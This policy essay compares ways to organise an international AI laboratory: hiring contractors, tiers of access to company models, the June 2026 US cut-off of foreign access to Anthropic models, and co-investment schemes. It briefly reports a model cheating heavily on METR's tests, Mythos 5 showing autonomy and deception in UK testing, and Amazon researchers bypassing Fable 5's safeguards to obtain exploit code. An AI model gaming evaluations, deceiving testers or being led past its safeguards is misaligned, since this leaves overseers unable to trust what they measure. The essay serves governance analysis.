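| Choose the contractor | Two-thirds | Depends on who holds the equity |
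| Pass intellectual property to a company | Two-thirds | Depends on who holds the equity |
| Deploy a model or release its weights | Two-thirds | Depends on who holds the equity |
| Set the contractor's price or extend its contract | Apparently a simple majority | Yes |
| Let a company train above 10²⁷ FLOP | Apparently a simple majority | Yes |
| Change the 10²⁷ threshold | Apparently a simple majority | Yes |

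So even if allies had a real say in appointing the first contractor, the United States could apparently renew the contract indefinitely without them. It could also let an American company train a rival model outside the laboratory. Members worried about either possibility would want to add contract terms, renewals and training permits to the list.

### How a contractor could become irreplaceable

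If the laboratory hires a company to build a model and receives the weights, it can run that model for as long as it likes. But to build a better one, it needs people who know which mixtures of data failed, how to restart a training run when chips break down, and why the engineers chose one setting over another. When the model is delivered, only the contractor has all this knowledge.

The contractor has an advantage when its contract comes up for renewal. If a new company would need $10 billion and a year to reach the same starting point, the existing contractor could raise its price by almost $10 billion and still be cheaper. It could ask for even more if members would pay to avoid the delay. Economists call this the hold-up problem. The contractor might instead ask for favours, such as permission to sell the model under its own name.

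Moonshot was three months behind its rivals even though it could not see their private code, which suggests that this advantage need not last long. An active competitor could therefore probably take over the laboratory's work after a fairly short delay.

MacAskill's compute limit, which protects the laboratory from outside rivals, could also remove the contractor's competitors. A company that lost the first competition would need permission to train above 10²⁷ FLOP. Without it, the company's best engineers would probably leave, many of them for the winner, and its knowledge of frontier training would go out of date. By the second competition, the laboratory might have only one serious bidder.

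The draft treaty doesn't mention this problem. There are three fairly standard remedies, and they would work best together.

The laboratory could hire two companies from the start. The US Air Force did something similar when it was unhappy with Pratt & Whitney, then the only supplier of engines for its F-15 and F-16 fighters. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative and from 1984 divided its orders between the two companies. This gave Pratt & Whitney a reason to improve its engine and its terms.

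An AI laboratory's main cost would be compute. If it could afford one training run three times the size of anyone else's but split its chips equally between two contractors, each could do a run only one and a half times the size, and much of the lead that MacAskill wants would disappear. A cheaper option is to pay a second company to reproduce the first company's work with perhaps 1% of the compute. This would show whether an outsider could follow the written instructions, though some problems appear only at full scale. The first company would probably object or charge more, because a competitor would see its methods.

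Buyers of important software often require the supplier to put its code in escrow, which means a third party holds the code and releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or breaks the contract. The laboratory could require the same for training code, data, weights and records of failed experiments. MacAskill's plan would partly do this for the weights by giving each founder a piece of the encrypted model and requiring two-thirds of them to agree to unlock it. But he includes this only if it proves technically feasible, and he leaves it out of the draft treaty.

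A deposit is useful only if it is complete and someone can make it work. The laboratory should have its own engineers rebuild a small model from the deposited files every few months, and hold back some of the contractor's pay if the rebuild fails.

The laboratory could place its own engineers in the contractor's teams to learn what nobody had written down. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for Intelsat in 1967, under which the manager would employ qualified people from member countries. Intelsat's new executive later had time to learn the job because its director general took office two years before COMSAT stopped managing the satellites.

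The laboratory's residents at the contractor would need to do real work, since observers would miss much of what mattered. The contractor might fear that the residents would take its secrets to the next bidder, which is partly why the laboratory would want them there. The contractor could also hire them away, and would probably be able to pay more than the laboratory. It would help to bar the contractor from recruiting them for a fixed period and to pay the best of them well above normal government salaries.

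### Government laboratories that companies run

The United States has long hired organisations to run publicly owned laboratories. The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate 16 of them. The government provides the sites, pays the costs and keeps officials nearby to supervise. The contractors, which include companies, universities and partnerships between them, employ the scientists and manage the work.

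This system makes a contractor easier to replace because the staff usually stay when the contractor changes. AT&T ran Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, from 1949 until 1993. Martin Marietta then took over and soon became part of Lockheed Martin, and Honeywell replaced Lockheed Martin in 2017. Each time, the government mainly changed the management, and most of the scientists kept their jobs and continued to use the same buildings, equipment and files.

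Under MacAskill's plan, the laboratory would control its data centres, half of them in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. But the engineers would still work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would leave when their employer's contract ended.

| | Intelsat under COMSAT | US national laboratories | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the main equipment? | Members jointly | The US government, in most cases | Apparently the laboratory |
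| Who employs the technical staff? | COMSAT and the manufacturers | The contractor | The contractor |
| Do staff stay if the contractor changes? | No, in general | Usually | Not under the draft |
| Who gets the technical knowledge? | Members had free access to it | It largely stays on site | Unclear beyond the finished models |

A laboratory could come closer to the American system by requiring the contractor to set up a separate subsidiary. The subsidiary's staff would work only on the laboratory's models and keep their records on its computers, and any new contractor would take over the whole subsidiary. Frontier companies would probably resist, because they would have to assign some of their best people to a unit they might lose. The engineers might resist too, unless the laboratory compensated them for giving up shares in the parent company.

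US procurement rules have also required the operators of such research centres to act in the public interest and avoid conflicts of interest. A university can usually accept these conditions fairly easily, but a frontier company that still sold its own models would find it much harder, because nearly everything its staff learned in the laboratory would help its commercial business.

Even under this system, contractors are not easy to remove. The University of California began running Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, in 1943 and did not have to compete for the contract until the 2000s, after a series of security and management failures. It won as part of a consortium with the engineering company Bechtel and others. When the government replaced that consortium in 2018, the university was a partner in the new one as well.

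## What if companies only supplied models to the laboratory?

Access to the companies' models might be enough for a laboratory that did only safety research. But a company can supply a model only as long as its government allows, as users around the world found in June 2026.

### Why a safety laboratory would need privileged access

Chatham House considers a CERN-like body that would study frontier models without building them. It argues that such a body would need privileged access to the companies' best models, their training data, and other material on their design and operation. The body could then compare the safety of rival companies' models better than any single company can. It would also have the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation, so it would be better protected from political pressure than a national laboratory.

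Companies can reasonably object that researchers may need to copy a model to design good tests for it, and that a copy could leak. A leak would hurt the company's business and might spread a dangerous model before anyone had finished testing it. The risk depends on how much the company hands over.

### Five levels of access

| Level | What the laboratory could study | What it could change | What it would keep if supply ended |
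|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | The model's answers | Only its own instructions to the model | Its test records |
| Research access | Unfiltered answers, full reasoning and perhaps some internal data | Which safeguards are switched on | Its test records |
| Licence to modify | How further training alters the model | Behaviour, within the company's limits | Usually an add-on that needs the original model |
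| Weights in a secure facility | Every internal calculation | The finished model, if the licence allows | A working model, if it may still run it |
| Weights and training code | How the company made the model | Everything, including the next version | A working model and the means to improve it |

With **paid access**, the laboratory would be an ordinary customer. It could count how often a model gives dangerous advice, but some of the answers might come from a different model. When the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 block a request, the company sends it to an older model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users get a notice, so researchers could discard those answers, but they would then learn little about how Fable 5 itself handles the most dangerous requests. Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse, which would be awkward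 for a laboratory that tested models with secret material.

**Research access** removes some of these obstacles. For example, Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. A company could also show researchers the model's full reasoning, or let them test unfinished versions from different stages of training. The models would still run on the company's computers, so the laboratory would have to trust that it was testing the model the public uses.

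Under a **licence to modify**, the laboratory could train the model further on its own examples, which is a good way to find out whether a model has hidden abilities or how easily someone could undo its safety training. But the laboratory would own very little of the result. Suppose one block of the model's weights has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, or 100 million numbers. A common method leaves that block unchanged, trains two thin blocks of 10,000 by 16 and 16 by 10,000, and adds their product to the original. The laboratory would have made 320,000 new numbers, about 0.3% as many as in the company's block, and they would be useless without that block.

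The company would also normally see the training examples. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) expect that governments will sometimes need to train models on classified or law enforcement data to develop defences. Few governments would send such data to a private company in another country.

They could avoid this if the company placed the **weights in a secure facility** that the laboratory controlled. Researchers could then trace which internal calculations lead a model to lie, or switch parts of it off and see what changes. Running a single copy could be fairly inexpensive. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up a terabyte, which would fit in the 1.28 terabytes of memory on 16 H100 chips. But a terabyte also fits on a portable drive, so the facility would need extremely good protection against theft. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install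 one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so at least one company has accepted this arrangement with its own government. A group of foreign governments would find it harder to get the same terms.

The laboratory could build the next model itself only if the company transferred its **weights and training code**. To check for sabotage, it would also need the training data. A company that handed all this over would have given up most of its trade secrets, and would probably want a price closer to a takeover's. Chatham House's proposal falls between the levels, since its researchers would study some of this material but not use it to build anything.

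### Starting with open weights

A laboratory could get something close to the fourth level without asking anyone, by downloading an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, and no one can recall a copy the laboratory has downloaded. Chatham House suggests that research into models' inner workings may not require the latest models, so open-weight ones could support a good deal of useful work.

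Studying open-weight models could not entirely replace the companies' cooperation. Developers seldom publish their training data, which makes it hard to rule out hidden behaviour planted during training. The laboratory also could not use open weights to study the filters and monitoring that companies put around their closed models. And a dangerous ability might appear first in a closed model.

The laboratory could develop its methods on open models, then ask companies for access only to repeat the most important experiments on their models. Companies would probably accept this more readily, because fewer researchers would need access, and for less time.

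### What government institutes get now

The closest existing practice is the testing that government AI security institutes do before companies release their models. Zelikow and colleagues report that by late 2024 the British and American institutes had agreed to work together and had begun testing unreleased models from three leading companies. In August 2024, the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had signed agreements for access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major models before and after release.

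The institutes now do substantial work of this kind. Before Fable 5 came out, the US government, Britain's institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

Most of this access is voluntary. An American executive order of June 2026 set up a process for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order described developers' participation as voluntary, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

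Britain has already found that a voluntary arrangement guarantees little. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first letting Britain's institute test it, although similar American bodies had access, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute predicts more such cases because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

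The European Union has a stronger legal position. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to AI models under the AI Act, as Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The Act lets the Commission ask for source code as well as access through an interface. But this power is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so a research laboratory would need its own right of access.

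Evaluators often say they need more time. When the British and American institutes published joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, they cautioned that limited time and resources had restricted what they could find. Zelikow and colleagues write that government agencies may also lack the expertise and equipment to do all the testing themselves.

Access does not guarantee a reliable result either. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that in June 2026 METR could not reliably measure one OpenAI model's abilities because the model cheated so much on the tests. Evaluators may also have to keep their best evidence private, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its report. An international laboratory would need the right to tell all its members what it found, including those whose companies compete with the supplier.

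### The June 2026 cut-off

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations early access to models that are very good at finding software flaws, so that they can fix the flaws before attackers find them. It began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced invitations to about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would be among them.

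Anthropic's announcement on 2 June was about Mythos Preview, a model earlier than Mythos 5, and each new partner had to meet security requirements before using it. ENISA had only been offered access, and Pisonero Hernández reported that the two sides were still negotiating how to make that access secure. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write instead that ENISA and NATO got access to Mythos 5 that day.

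Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

American officials gave more than one reason for the order. It warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which relied on a copy seen by Reuters. An official told Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to delay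 the release. The official also said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems.

Anthropic traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same flaws. All the models it tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if its tests were sound, the order kept allies from using an American model while denying attackers little that they couldn't get from other models.

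On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, all of them American. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide again on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity.

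European bodies waited much longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over its foreign partners. The EU confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing the model, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That was more than 100 days after the offer and nine days after Anthropic released the next version. The export controls applied for only 18 of those days. Techzine reports that the two sides spent months arguing over the scope of ENISA's access, which covers only defensive uses.

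Anthropic had wanted to supply the model, and no one had accused ENISA of misusing it. Moving an international laboratory to the United States would not have helped, since the order applied to foreign nationals there too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can impose such licence requirements by private letter, and has often done so for chip exports to China. Its use of the power against Anthropic was broader than any before. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026).

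When the department lifted the order, it reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

### A cheap arrangement with no say in training

Supplying models would cost far less than the alternatives, because the laboratory could spend nearly all its budget on research instead of training runs. It could also start within months, even if negotiations moved at the pace of ENISA's, whereas a new data centre usually takes years.

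Companies have good reasons to agree to supply models, since they keep their property and get expert testing. Project Glasswing's first partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws, which served the public and gave Anthropic useful publicity. In June, Anthropic promised the US government early access to important new models, help from its technical staff, and a large amount of compute for testing and research. It might offer less to an international laboratory, because the laboratory could not stop it from selling its products.

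Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey object that access does not make a model safe. In July 2026 Britain's institute found Mythos 5 behaving alarmingly during cybersecurity tests, and said it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. A laboratory with a supplied model could discover such behaviour and warn its members, but only the company could change the training that caused it.

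Anthropic responded quickly to the Amazon report, but the government was keeping the company's newest products off the market at the time. Anthropic also changed a filter around the model, which is much easier than retraining the model. A laboratory that found a deeper problem would need some way to make the company act, such as a law in member countries that tied sales to the laboratory's findings.

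Members might also dislike their supplier's other work. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in operations against adversaries. A country that feared American spying would hesitate to send the laboratory's most sensitive tests through that company.

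### Terms that could make supply more reliable

The University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A contract with Anthropic can't bind the Commerce Department, and contracts commonly excuse a company that stops supplying because the law requires it. Lawsuits are also slow. Legion, a legal AI start-up, went to court on 23 June because its developers in Canada had lost access, but the government lifted the order a week later.

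The United States could give the laboratory a standing export licence by treaty. It would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, the reason it gave in June. Members could at least limit the exception by requiring written reasons and a joint review, and by making any suspension expire after, say, 14 days unless the US president renewed it.

A government can break even a formal promise. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel to India's Tarapur nuclear power station for 30 years. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1978 Congress restricted nuclear exports to countries that refused full inspections. American deliveries ended, and France took over in 1982. When the two countries made a new nuclear agreement in 2008, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve that could cover future interruptions.

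An AI laboratory could build up a similar reserve by holding **weights in escrow** outside the supplier's country. The model would not run out as uranium does, but it would go out of date. Escrow under a building contract mainly protects the buyer if the contractor fails, but the laboratory's release conditions would also have to cover a government order. Depositing the weights would be an export, so the United States would have to license it in advance. The June order also covered re-exports and transfers within a country, so American law might restrict what the laboratory did with weights it already held. Without an American guarantee, escrow would protect the laboratory better against a bankrupt or unwilling company than against the US government.

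**Notice periods** have the same weakness. A company could promise six months' warning before it retired a model or changed its terms. But no government would wait six months if it thought foreign spies were using a model. Governments often publish export rules in advance, but the June order came with little notice, according to Fiona Phillips, a lawyer quoted by SC Media UK. A government might be more willing to let the laboratory keep the previous model while it investigated the new one, since the June order did not restrict Anthropic's older models.

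The laboratory could also ask the United States to approve it by name before any emergency. Anthropic had to cut off all its customers because it did not know who was foreign. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 were those on the government's list. A laboratory with a fixed, vetted staff would be easy to add to such a list, and the United States would give up little by agreeing.

A second supplier would help only if it came from another country. ENISA had OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's, but in late June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. A laboratory that relied on both companies could have lost access to their newest models in the same month, while an open-weight model running on the laboratory's own computers would have kept working.

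## What if companies invested in the laboratory?

Co-investment would cover some of the governments' costs and give companies a reason to want the laboratory to succeed, which they might not have if they only supplied a model. But investors usually expect profits and votes in return, while governments want to control the laboratory, even when that costs it money.

Four proposals deal with this conflict differently. The International Center for Future Generations would let companies help fund a European laboratory but keep them off its board. Belfield would have the United States, its allies and the leading companies build frontier models together. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggests leaving development to companies and letting people and governments around the world buy their shares. *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, from Rufo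 Guerreschi's Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, describes a state-run laboratory that AI companies would be paid to join.

| | European "CERN for AI" | Allied partnership | Open Global Investment | Global Public Benefit AI Lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | The EU, member countries and private partners: €30–35 billion over three years | The US, its allies, companies and large investors: eventually hundreds of billions of dollars | Mostly private investors, plus any governments that buy shares | Mainly outside investors, who recover their money from revenue: at least $15 billion to start |
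| Who votes? | Member countries | The US government decides and consults the others | Shareholders, some with many more votes than others | Member states and citizens, with temporary privileges for early joiners |
| Who owns the results? | The laboratory, with partial rights for some funders | Unsettled, though partners get access | The company | Apparently the laboratory, with permanent access for partner companies |
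| Which companies qualify? | Those that pass a security screening | Leading Western AI, cloud and chip companies | Any AGI developer that opens its shares to the world | Any, with better terms for the first seven |

### A European laboratory with private partners

About €25 billion of the European laboratory's budget would go to data centres. The International Center for Future Generations hopes that data-centre operators will invest at the start, along with chipmakers and drug companies that need a secure place to use AI. Companies could later support a particular research programme with money, staff or data and receive part of the intellectual property. The laboratory would also earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing power.

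Investing would not give companies a vote. Politicians from the member countries would make up the board, and companies could only advise it. The center argues that AI is already political, so open political control is better than a board that looks neutral but allows hidden influence.

Investors would also find it hard to predict what they could sell. The laboratory would publish its early models for anyone to use. Once models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to approved companies in return for funding. If the danger became extreme, it would keep the weights and sell access itself, so a company that had invested in order to sell the laboratory's models might no longer be able to.

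The center recommends setting up the laboratory as a **Joint Undertaking**. Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to create such bodies to carry out its research programmes. The European Commission proposes a founding regulation, and national ministers adopt it. The new body can then hire staff, sign contracts and combine money from the EU, national governments and industry.

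Companies usually join through industry associations and often contribute staff time and equipment instead of cash. The founding regulation sets how much power they get in return. In the Innovative Health Initiative, which funds medical research, the Commission has half the votes and industry associations share the other half. In EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers, industry associations are also members, but only the Commission and the participating countries vote on the governing board. The center's plan is much closer to EuroHPC.

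A Joint Undertaking may distribute profits to its members if its board approves, although many reinvest them. Under the center's plan, companies would have no votes on the board, so they would depend on its other members to approve their share of the profits. They would probably want their returns written into a contract before they invested.

The center chose this legal form after commissioning a comparison of six institutions, including CERN and Euratom. It thinks a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to create, whereas EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EuroHPC hired slowly, and had only 36 staff at the end of 2023. The center blames this partly on restrictive employment rules that EuroHPC chose for itself and that an AI laboratory would have to avoid.

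### A partnership led by the United States

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield lists possible partners from the whole supply chain, including Nvidia, the Dutch machine maker ASML, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, the large cloud companies, and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

The partners would begin with a pilot. They would commit to buying the next generation of AI chips before it was ready, then build a cluster in the United States and train one frontier model. If that went well, they would do it again on a larger scale. Eventually the remaining private and national projects could join, and chipmakers might sell their best chips only to the partnership for a time. Companies might therefore join early for fear of losing their chip supply later, and those that joined as co-investors could end up absorbed into the partnership.

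Belfield's main precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States worked with allied countries and Lockheed Martin was the lead contractor. Allies joined at three levels, and those that paid more received more technology, better chances to bid for work and earlier access to the aircraft. The precedent is more useful for governments than for companies, because Lockheed Martin was mainly a supplier. The programme also became notorious for delays and rising costs, as Belfield acknowledges.

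Belfield has good reasons for wanting companies as partners. Buying them outright would cost trillions, and their investors are already willing to pay for frontier AI. American governments have tried to attract private money into clean energy instead of borrowing trillions to pay for it themselves, and he expects them to do the same with AI. A partnership that let companies profit would also be less likely to end in lawsuits or a stock market crash.

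The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the other partners. Allies and companies could object or withdraw. But withdrawal is a much stronger threat before the data centres are built, because a company that left later could not take its share of an American cluster with it. ASML and TSMC would keep more influence than a financial investor, since every new generation of chips would need their help.

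Belfield does not say who would own the models. The partnership might run them centrally and give partners access, or send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country. A company like OpenAI would want to know which, because the partnership might compete with its products. Belfield also compares private, national and allied projects on seven tests. The allied project ranks first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but last on feasibility.

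### Buying shares in companies instead

Open Global Investment is an alternative to an international AI laboratory. Under it, other countries would share the profits of existing companies and gain some influence over them. Bostrom describes the proposal as close to the status quo, and Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 has brought the two closer.

In the fullest version, one leading company would sell shares worldwide, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. Ordinary shares would have one vote each. Other shares might have 10 or 1,000 votes each, and the company could reserve these for its founders or for citizens of countries that accepted common rules on AI. The host government would still regulate the company and could block a dangerous product.

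These share classes can sharply separate profit from control. Suppose a company has 900 million shares with one vote each and one million with 1,000 votes each, and every share earns the same profit. The owners of the special shares would receive 0.1% of the profits but have 53% of the votes. Anthropic's founders already have a narrow majority on most questions through their single special share, so people around the world could buy stock without gaining much say.

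Bostrom thinks companies would prefer open investment to the main alternatives. A laboratory like CERN would need huge public funding, take years to set up and threaten the companies' business. A laboratory like Intelsat could hire companies, but he suspects they would rather run their own projects than work under contract. Open investment would let them keep their projects and raise money from private investors.

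He also expects wide shareholding to protect the companies from seizure by governments. If politicians, pension funds and wealthy families in many countries owned shares, they would have a personal reason to oppose it. Mining companies that invest in countries with weak courts sometimes take on prominent local families as partners for the same reason.

Bostrom trusts American property law more than American promises to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed during the Second World War to continue their atomic cooperation after it ended, but Congress cut Britain off in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb. Congress can also override a ratified treaty by passing a later law. Shareholders, by contrast, can rely on their constitutional right to compensation if the government takes their property.

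This is a good argument about money but a weaker one about access. A foreign investor in Anthropic would have kept its shares during the June 2026 cut-off but lost access to the newest models. The US government would also tax the company's profits before foreign shareholders received any. Bostrom accepts that other countries might prefer an Intelsat-style body for that reason.

Bostrom's argument about fairness depends on the comparison he chooses. He measures inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *p* of the world's people share the gains equally and everyone else gets nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so the coefficient for a purely American government project is 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, which is slightly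 more equal.

An international laboratory does better on the same formula. The nine founders proposed for Intelsat for AGI have about 9% of the world's people, which gives 0.91. Before taxes, open shareholding therefore does better than a national project and about as well as an international one. Both government figures are generous because they assume that every citizen of a participating country benefits equally.

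### What critics say about open investment

One commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where Bostrom's paper appeared, had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic because of the risks of AI. The commenter objected that the model would legitimise an enormous windfall for founders and early investors who had made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied that governments should not confiscate the gains of people who had followed the existing rules, but could tax the largest gains more heavily. He suggested, for example, an extra 10% tax on gains above $1 trillion.

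Another commenter pointed out that investors in China could not rely on the same legal protection. Bostrom answered that this makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable, because a company would fit the model only if its foreign investors had reasonable protection. This keeps the definition consistent but weakens the proposal, since foreigners would gain very little from the model if a Chinese company reached AGI first.

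Critics also asked what would stop a company from using AGI to seize power. Bostrom replied that a government project could do the same, and that under his model both the company and its host government would have to approve a dangerous system. Requiring both approvals is an advantage over a secret government project, but less clearly one over an international laboratory, which could require the approval of several governments.

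Bostrom answered several criticisms by saying that governments could add regulation. The strongest objection came from a commenter, who noted that his case also relied on the model being cheap for governments and acceptable to companies, and that demanding rules might make it neither. Bostrom replied that companies would still prefer government investment to closure, nationalisation or a well-funded public rival. He is probably right, but their support would then depend on a credible threat of one of those alternatives.

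### A laboratory that pays companies to join

The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative makes companies the most generous offer of the four. They would contribute staff, expertise and part of their intellectual property, and receive:

- **A share of revenue**, which member states and client companies would help to guarantee through long-term purchase agreements.
- **Permanent access** to the laboratory's models, infrastructure and intellectual property.
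- **Freedom to compete**, since they could go on developing and selling their own AI within agreed safety limits.
- **Early-joiner benefits**, with temporary economic and decision-making advantages for the first seven companies and states.

The last benefit addresses a real problem, since every company would rather wait and see whether the others join. But it fits poorly with the rest of the plan. The initiative would give private funders non-voting shares to limit their influence, yet give the first companies extra influence for joining early.

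The initiative would raise most of the money through project finance, in which investors fund a single project and are repaid from its revenue. This works well for a toll road or a dam, where costs and demand are fairly predictable. However, the initiative says its initial $15 billion would have to increase five- to tenfold each year, unless developers found much more efficient methods. At that rate, the amount would reach $375 billion to $1.5 trillion after two years, yet the initiative expects the laboratory to support itself within three or four years.

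In 2024 the initiative reported consultations with the United Nations missions of four African and South American states, and discussions with three of the five leading AI companies. These were expressions of interest, not commitments. The initiative was then seeking early investments of $50,000 to $300,000, far less than $15 billion.

### Europe's AI gigafactories

The EU's planned AI gigafactories are the closest real-world test of whether private investors will share the cost of frontier-scale computing with governments. They would be data centres, not laboratories, so their owners would rent out computing power and would not have to train any models.

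The plan has grown and its timetable has slipped since Abecassis and colleagues described five sites by 2027. Companies and public bodies submitted 76 expressions of interest in 2025. After this response, the EU raised the number of sites it would support to seven, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. It opened bidding on 30 July 2026. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target to start operations.

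The EU hopes for about €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment for its AI gigafactories. Only about €1 billion is committed so far, according to Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that this comes from the current EU budget, and that another €4 billion depends on the post-2027 budget. Participating countries must at least match both sums.

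The EU and the participating countries will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, but no public money will pay for construction. The EU's promise cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. If that equipment cost €4 billion, the EU could promise up to €680 million, and the countries would have to promise at least as much. The private owners would still have to raise the full €4 billion first, then find customers for the remaining capacity.

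Public support for a particular site could be much smaller. Portugal plans to bid for a gigafactory at Sines. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that the bid includes up to €200 million of public money for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. The combined maximum of €400 million would be 8% to 10% of the €4 billion to €5 billion that the Commission thinks each site needs.

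By 22 October the Commission had received no bids. It moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Bidders for large contracts often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids is only mild evidence that investors had lost interest. Still, it contrasts with the enthusiasm of 2025, when nobody had to commit money. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce told Portuguese media in September that German investors' main worry about Sines was bureaucracy.

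Costs are another obstacle. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) cites a Commission report that found electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China. A customer who doesn't need a European site may therefore find cheaper computing elsewhere.

The Commission's answer is to let non-European companies in as customers. The gigafactories will use American chips regardless. Bidders may also sign up the big American cloud companies as "anchor" customers, whose large contracts would reassure investors. Services these companies sell from a gigafactory may be exempt from the rules on European sovereignty. Open Future objects that the project could come to rely on the same companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. This is a fair criticism, though the gigafactory's owners would keep the building and the chips when a cloud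 company's contract ended.

An international laboratory could be a better anchor customer. All seven sites would cost €28 billion to €35 billion, at €4 billion to €5 billion each, which is about the whole budget that the International Center for Future Generations proposes for a laboratory. The laboratory could instead rent one or two sites, which would give it frontier-scale computing without paying for construction and give the owners a large customer that European governments control.

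### Why Galileo's investors never signed

The EU has already failed once to share the cost of a strategic technology with companies. In the early 2000s, it planned to build Galileo, its satellite navigation system, as a public-private partnership. A Joint Undertaking negotiated with the companies, which were supposed to pay about two-thirds of the €2.1 billion cost of launching the full system. They would then operate it for 20 years and recover their money from users and public payments.

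Two groups competed for the Galileo contract but merged their bids in 2005, which left the EU with only one bidder, a consortium of eight companies. The companies argued over how to divide the work and where to put the offices. They also refused to accept much of the risk, because they had not designed the system and did not want to pay if it failed. Above all, they could not predict how much anyone would pay for Galileo when the American GPS was free.

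The talks collapsed in 2007, and the EU took over the project with €3.4 billion of public money. In 2009, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the planned partnership had been unrealistic.

A laboratory that sold its models would also have to compete with free alternatives, in this case open-weight models. Investors are much more confident about AI than they were about satellite navigation, as Anthropic's valuation shows, but they might doubt that a new public laboratory would win customers. Guaranteed government purchases would help, as they should for the gigafactories, but only if they covered a large part of the laboratory's costs.

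### Who loses first, and who decides?

Governments could attract nervous investors by agreeing to take the first losses. Suppose a laboratory costs €10 billion, of which governments pay €3.5 billion and companies pay €6.5 billion. They share any gain in proportion to what they paid. But if the laboratory ends up worth less than €10 billion, the governments bear the first €3.5 billion of the loss, so the companies lose money only if it is worth less than €6.5 billion.

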